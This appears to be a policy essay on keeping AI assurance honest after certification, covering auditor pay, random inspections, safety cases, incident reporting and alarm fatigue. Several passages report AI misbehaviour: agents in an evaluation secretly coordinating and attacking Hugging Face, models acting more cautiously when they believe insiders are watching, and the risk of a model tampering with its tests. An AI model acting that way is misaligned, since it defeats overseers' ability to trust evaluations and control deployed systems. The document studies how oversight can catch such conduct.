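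The contrast between opinion and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The change of −0.11 in objectivity is statistically significant and the change of −0.09 in self-belief is not, but either would move the average person only to about the 46th percentile of the unlabelled group. The margin of error for self-belief under the strongest warning runs from −0.20 to +0.02, so the label may have had a small effect that the experiment could not establish. The result for repairing the dispute is clearer, at least for the strongest label, because the data rule out even the smallest improvement the team had decided in advance would matter.

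The warnings did not identify which replies were flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues note that fact-checkers' labels on particular false claims reduce belief in them, and suggest that flattery may be harder to discount because it concerns readers' views of themselves. A line such as "not tested on children" resembles a fact-checker's label because it identifies the cases to doubt, and it does not concern the nurse's view of themselves. It may therefore work better than the flattery warnings, although nobody has tested it with nurses.

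A caveat can also change the behaviour of the person who gives it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested figures about $4 higher when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers may have felt that disclosure gave them permission to exaggerate. An assessor who has stated a certificate's limits in a footnote may likewise feel free to overstate the result in the headline.

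Disclosure seems to influence producers more than consumers. A review of food labelling by Shangguan and colleagues (2019) found that labels cut consumers' calorie intake by about 7 per cent, while manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in their products by about 64 per cent. Public campaigns against trans fat will have contributed, but the healthier products also reached shoppers who never read labels. AI developers may likewise fix a weakness before an auditor can publish it.

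### Features that work unread

A certificate's end date can take effect even if nobody reads it, provided a computer enforces it. Each morning, a hospital's software could compare TriageAid's version number and settings with those on the certificate, and switch the model off if they differ or the certificate has expired. It could also hide the model's suggestion for any patient under 18, so that a nurse doesn't need to know that nobody tested the model on children.

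Contracts can also enforce a certificate's limits and expiry date. If a hospital's purchasing department requires an AAL-2 audit less than a year old, the nurses can rely on the hospital's lawyers to understand the levels. The explanations of doubt in METR's reviews can't be enforced this way. A skilled reader with some power over the developer, such as a regulator or an insurer, has to turn a finding like "low, but only because the model is weak" into a condition on the next model.

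Automatic limits annoy people, and they can lose political support. In the early 1970s, American regulators required that new cars not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated the device, many disconnected it, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974. A nurse who wants TriageAid's suggestion for a 17-year-old can get around the age limit by entering 18. If TriageAid switches itself off on a crowded night in March and the department has no plan for returning to ordinary triage, somebody will find a way to switch it back on and may leave the lock disabled.

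## Keeping checks going after a certificate is issued

Expiry dates and software locks can enforce only what the assessor knew at the time of the test. Someone has to keep examining the system to find later problems, and their willingness to report bad news depends a good deal on who pays them.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

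Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants. For two years, the plants in this half had different rules:

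- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

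Towards the end, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. At those plants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, and many of these were just inside the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

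Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment, plants would keep hiring lenient auditors. The more readings an auditor falsifies, the harder it is to evade back-checks. If each reading has a one in five chance of being back-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 11 per cent chance of escaping every check.

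### Paying for AI audits

The market for AI audits looks much like Gujarat's before the experiment. The Illinois law requires audits from January 2028, and each developer hires its own auditor, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The auditor must be free of specified conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The companies that signed the White House accord are also hiring their own auditors, as Stan reported.

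California will open its register of AI auditors by 2029. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted version forbids this only during the audit, along with any interest likely to impair the auditor's independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate.

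These rules resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat. AI auditors may have more to lose, since their clients are famous and journalists will read the reports. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor, but that risk did not stop the firm from approving the books.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closer to the Gujarat reforms. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would oversee accredited auditors, fund their work through industry fees and assign them to developers. The plan was published in September and is still only a proposal. Its obvious weakness is that the fees are optional, so a developer that expects a bad report can stay out and choose a more lenient auditor. Developers would have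 a stronger reason to take part if large customers or insurers required clearinghouse audits.

Britain has concentrated on auditors' skills. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but found that independent assessors made up a fairly small part of it. The government planned a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million innovation fund. These measures could make auditors more competent, but clients would still choose and pay them. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, and it is unclear whether its successor will carry out the plan.

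Back-checks would be easier for AI than for factories in one way, because a factory's emissions change from week to week, while a second team can put the same questions to exactly the same version of a model if the developer keeps a copy. But nobody has a standard method for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer, whereas chemists agree on how to measure sulphur dioxide. If auditors earned a bonus for matching a second team's results, they would prefer tests that give the same answer twice, whether or not those tests mattered. A clearinghouse could instead pay bonuses for repeatable measurements and a flat fee for work that requires judgement.

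Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) criticizes the Illinois law for depending on a profession that does not exist yet.

### Inspections at random

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent after an inspection and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent. The researchers used insurance claims rather than companies' own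 injury logs, because inspectors often order a company to keep better records, which makes injuries seem to rise.

The effect lasted at least five years. In American hospitals, by contrast, deaths fell during inspection weeks but returned to their usual level soon after the inspectors left. One possible reason for the difference is that a factory inspector can order a safety guard for a dangerous machine, and the guard stays in place after the inspection.

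The study was not quite a true experiment. The Department of Labor rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate, because the researchers did not have the list Cal/OSHA randomly chose from and had to find comparable firms themselves. But injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the estimate is probably close. Levine very roughly estimated that each inspection avoided $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. Certified workplaces are usually safer already, so an inspector would probably prevent fewer injuries there.

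The threat of an inspection can also make companies more careful, depending on the penalty, although the California study did not measure this. In Illinois, a developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation of the AI law and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Suppose a developer could save $2 million by skipping some required tests and had a one in five chance of being caught. The expected fine for a first violation would be at most $200,000, and the fine would have to be $10 million to cancel out the saving. The rest of the deterrent would have to come from bad publicity or the loss of a certificate.

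Experts disagree about the value of randomly sampling what an AI system did in ordinary use, the equivalent of a surprise visit. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, replies that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, because a sample of real conversations can show how often customers encounter a known kind of failure, while a deliberate search can find failures that no one has encountered yet.

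### Safety cases that can reopen

A safety case can help inspectors know what to look for, because it sets out the argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, together with the evidence and assumptions behind it. If a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong, a reader can trace which claims depended on it, which isn't possible with a certificate alone because it gives only the conclusion. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s.

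UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, makes safety cases easier to keep up to date. Developers following it attach "safety performance indicators" to the claims and assumptions in a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and developers keep taking the measurement after the vehicles are on the road. Suppose one assumption is that a car loses track of a pedestrian no more than once in 10,000 encounters. If road records show this happening five times as often, the assumption is false and the developer has to revise the case, even if nobody has been hurt.

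The same method would work for TriageAid, the invented model that suggests how urgently patients need a doctor. According to its certificate, nobody had tested whether nurses catch the model's mistakes. A safety case can list as an assumption that nurses do catch them, and the people who maintain the case can keep checking whether that is true.

| Part | In TriageAid's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 5 per cent of adults who need intensive care within a day end up in the bottom three urgency levels. |
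| Evidence | In the assessor's test, the model put 8 per cent of these patients in the bottom three levels. |
| Assumption | Nurses move at least half of them up to the top two levels. |
| Argument | That leaves 4 per cent, which is within the limit. |
| Indicator | The number of patients whom nurses moved up, out of the last 50 whom the model rated too low |
| Threshold | 18 or fewer reopens the case. |

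The hospital can get these numbers from its records, which contain the model's suggestion, the nurse's decision and any later move to intensive care. The count is slightly unfair to nurses, because a patient they catch early may recover without intensive care and so not be counted.

If nurses catch half of the model's mistakes, the count will still fall to 18 or fewer by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If they have come to trust the model and now catch only 30 per cent, the indicator has an 86 per cent chance of reopening the case. The case should be reopened then, because 5.6 per cent of urgent patients would end up in the bottom three levels. The model's error rate needs an indicator too, because the test's margin of error allowed for a rate of up to 12 per cent, and the argument fails at any rate above 10 per cent even if nurses catch half of the mistakes.

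This check is slow for a single hospital. It takes about 625 urgent patients to find 50 that the model rated too low, so a hospital with five urgent patients a day would wait four months for a result. Ten such hospitals that pooled their records would have one in less than two weeks.

The hospital also needs to decide in advance what it will do if it reopens the case. It might hide the model's suggestion until the nurse has entered their own rating, and keep doing so until the count recovers. Without a plan, the hospital may do no more than arrange a meeting.

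### When the safety case becomes a formality

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot air pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. The people who wrote the actual safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open but gave the impression that it had finished. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by the people who run the aircraft, and wanted to call them "risk cases"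 so that authors would not start from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers started from the opposite conclusion and tried to show that the model was not safe to use as proposed. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and the model did badly on tests of each.

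The evidence was narrower than it looked because nine of the 11 tests of awareness depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues judged the results moderately good evidence that the model lacked the behaviours in the tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use.

They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had hidden anything. This example weakens DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight of staff prevents severe harm, but it is less relevant to deliberate sabotage, which the safety case was mainly about. Another of their examples, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

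Their most useful criticism concerns what even excellent test scores would leave out:

- whether the model in use is still the one that the developer tested
- whether the testing software works, and whether a model used inside the company could tamper with it
- whether managers will keep up their oversight when it becomes expensive
- whether the people running the tests are competent and feel free to report bad results.

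An audit of the company's procedures, such as the one for ISO/IEC 42001, could help with several of these questions, whereas more tests of the model would not settle any of them.

DeepMind's safety case relies on models lacking certain abilities. Barrett and colleagues also point out that developers are trying to improve some of these, such as awareness of context. They want each safety case to state when it stops being valid, for instance after a model update, a jump in ability or a wider release. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used this case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. DeepMind did publish its argument and tests, which let outsiders find the flaws.

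### Evidence from outside the assessment

People who use a system, or are hurt by it, often find faults that an assessor never looked for. A reporting scheme can collect these faults in a shared register. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 uses, and 50 companies each use the system 100,000 times a year. Each company will see the fault about once a year and may dismiss it as a fluke, but the register would show about 50 cases each year.

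The Illinois law requires frontier developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. According to Cooley, large developers must also send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds that employees will have confidential ways to report concerns and will be protected if they do.

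Incidents inside a company can be serious. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. An assessor who tested one agent at a time would not have discovered this coordination.

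People are more likely to report their mistakes if they won't be punished for them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A nurse who accepts a bad suggestion from TriageAid would need similar protection. Otherwise, the hospital would hear mainly about mistakes that somebody else noticed.

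Independent researchers can find faults that a company has hidden from its assessors. In 2013 a team from West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars while driving them around California. Two were Volkswagens that had passed the official laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions during it.

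The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can borrow a car and drive it. But an AI developer can close a researcher's account, and outsiders can't reach a model that the developer uses only internally. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. A certification scheme could make this promise a condition of the certificate.

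Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to staff more than to a million documents. But he and Lilian Edwards, a specialist in technology law, told Krywko that auditors who work beside the staff every day will find it hard to criticise them. Models may also respond differently to insiders. Transluce found in August 2026 that leading models gave slightly more cautious answers on average when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI company, which is a reason to run some tests from ordinary customer accounts.

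Lawsuits can also uncover evidence, provided that a certificate does not end them early. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, as General Motors did for the Chevrolet Cobalt. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued. Their lawyer's engineer took ignition switches apart and discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. The older switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2014 GM recalled 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths. If the certificate had been a complete defence, the engineer might never have examined the switches.

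Liability is a slow way to find faults, since the recall came nearly four years after Melton's death. It also gives companies a reason not to document their weaknesses. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, suggests that developers review how legal privilege applies to their audits. The study of American environmental laws suggests a compromise: protect the findings of a company's own audits but leave it liable for the harm it causes. But an injured person might then never see the document that proves what the company knew.

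### Cost and alarm fatigue

Continuous checking may cost less than developers fear. The review of DeepMind's safety case took six people one day a week for three months, or about four months of one person's time. At that rate, reviewing every monthly release would take about four full-time reviewers. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford this, but a start-up with ten staff can't, so a scheme should demand less of systems that can do less harm.

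Time is a harder problem than money, because a developer with monthly releases would put out three more versions during a three-month review. A well-organised safety case reduces the delay by letting reviewers examine the whole argument once and then only the parts that an update affects.

Too many alarms can be as bad as none, as Target's ignored warnings suggest. If TriageAid's safety case had 20 independent indicators like the one for nurses, each with a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one would go off by chance in almost half of all rounds of checking. Staff would soon stop taking them seriously. If the hospital lowered the threshold from 18 patients to 15, a false alarm would occur in only about 6 per cent of rounds. But if nurses had slipped to catching 30 per cent of mistakes, the chance of noticing would fall from 86 per cent to 57 per cent. A better plan is to keep the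 strict threshold only for the few assumptions whose failure could kill someone.

People who monitor a system also get worse at spotting faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When one picture in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30 per cent. People monitoring an AI system that rarely fails may therefore become less reliable, even if they don't know it has a certificate.

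Airports deal with this by adding false images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The images give screeners more practice and let managers see who is still paying attention. A company could plant known errors among the AI outputs its staff review, as long as it removed them before they reached a customer.

### Monitoring as a new box to tick

Planted errors also help answer the objection that monitoring will become another formality. A developer that chooses its own indicators can pick ones that will never reach their thresholds, then report years of clean results. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. An outsider can plant errors to find out whether anyone is checking, which clean reports alone cannot show.

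A regulator can also check whether suspiciously many results fall just within the limit. In Gujarat, false pollution readings clustered just below the limit. If many developers report failure rates slightly below a threshold and hardly any report rates slightly above it, someone should repeat the measurements. This check works only if developers have to submit their measured failure rates rather than a statement that they passed.

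The objection that auditors are falling behind is harder to answer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. When older models recognised the person they were talking to, their written reasoning sometimes showed it. Steinhardt says that newer models' reasoning no longer does, and that researchers don't really know how to solve this.

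Many of the checks needed after certification do not require auditors to understand a model as well as its developers do. An ordinary auditor can check which version customers are using, count incidents and find out whether anyone responded to an alarm. Even if nobody can tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, an auditor can check which systems the model has permission to change and whether a person has to approve the changes first.
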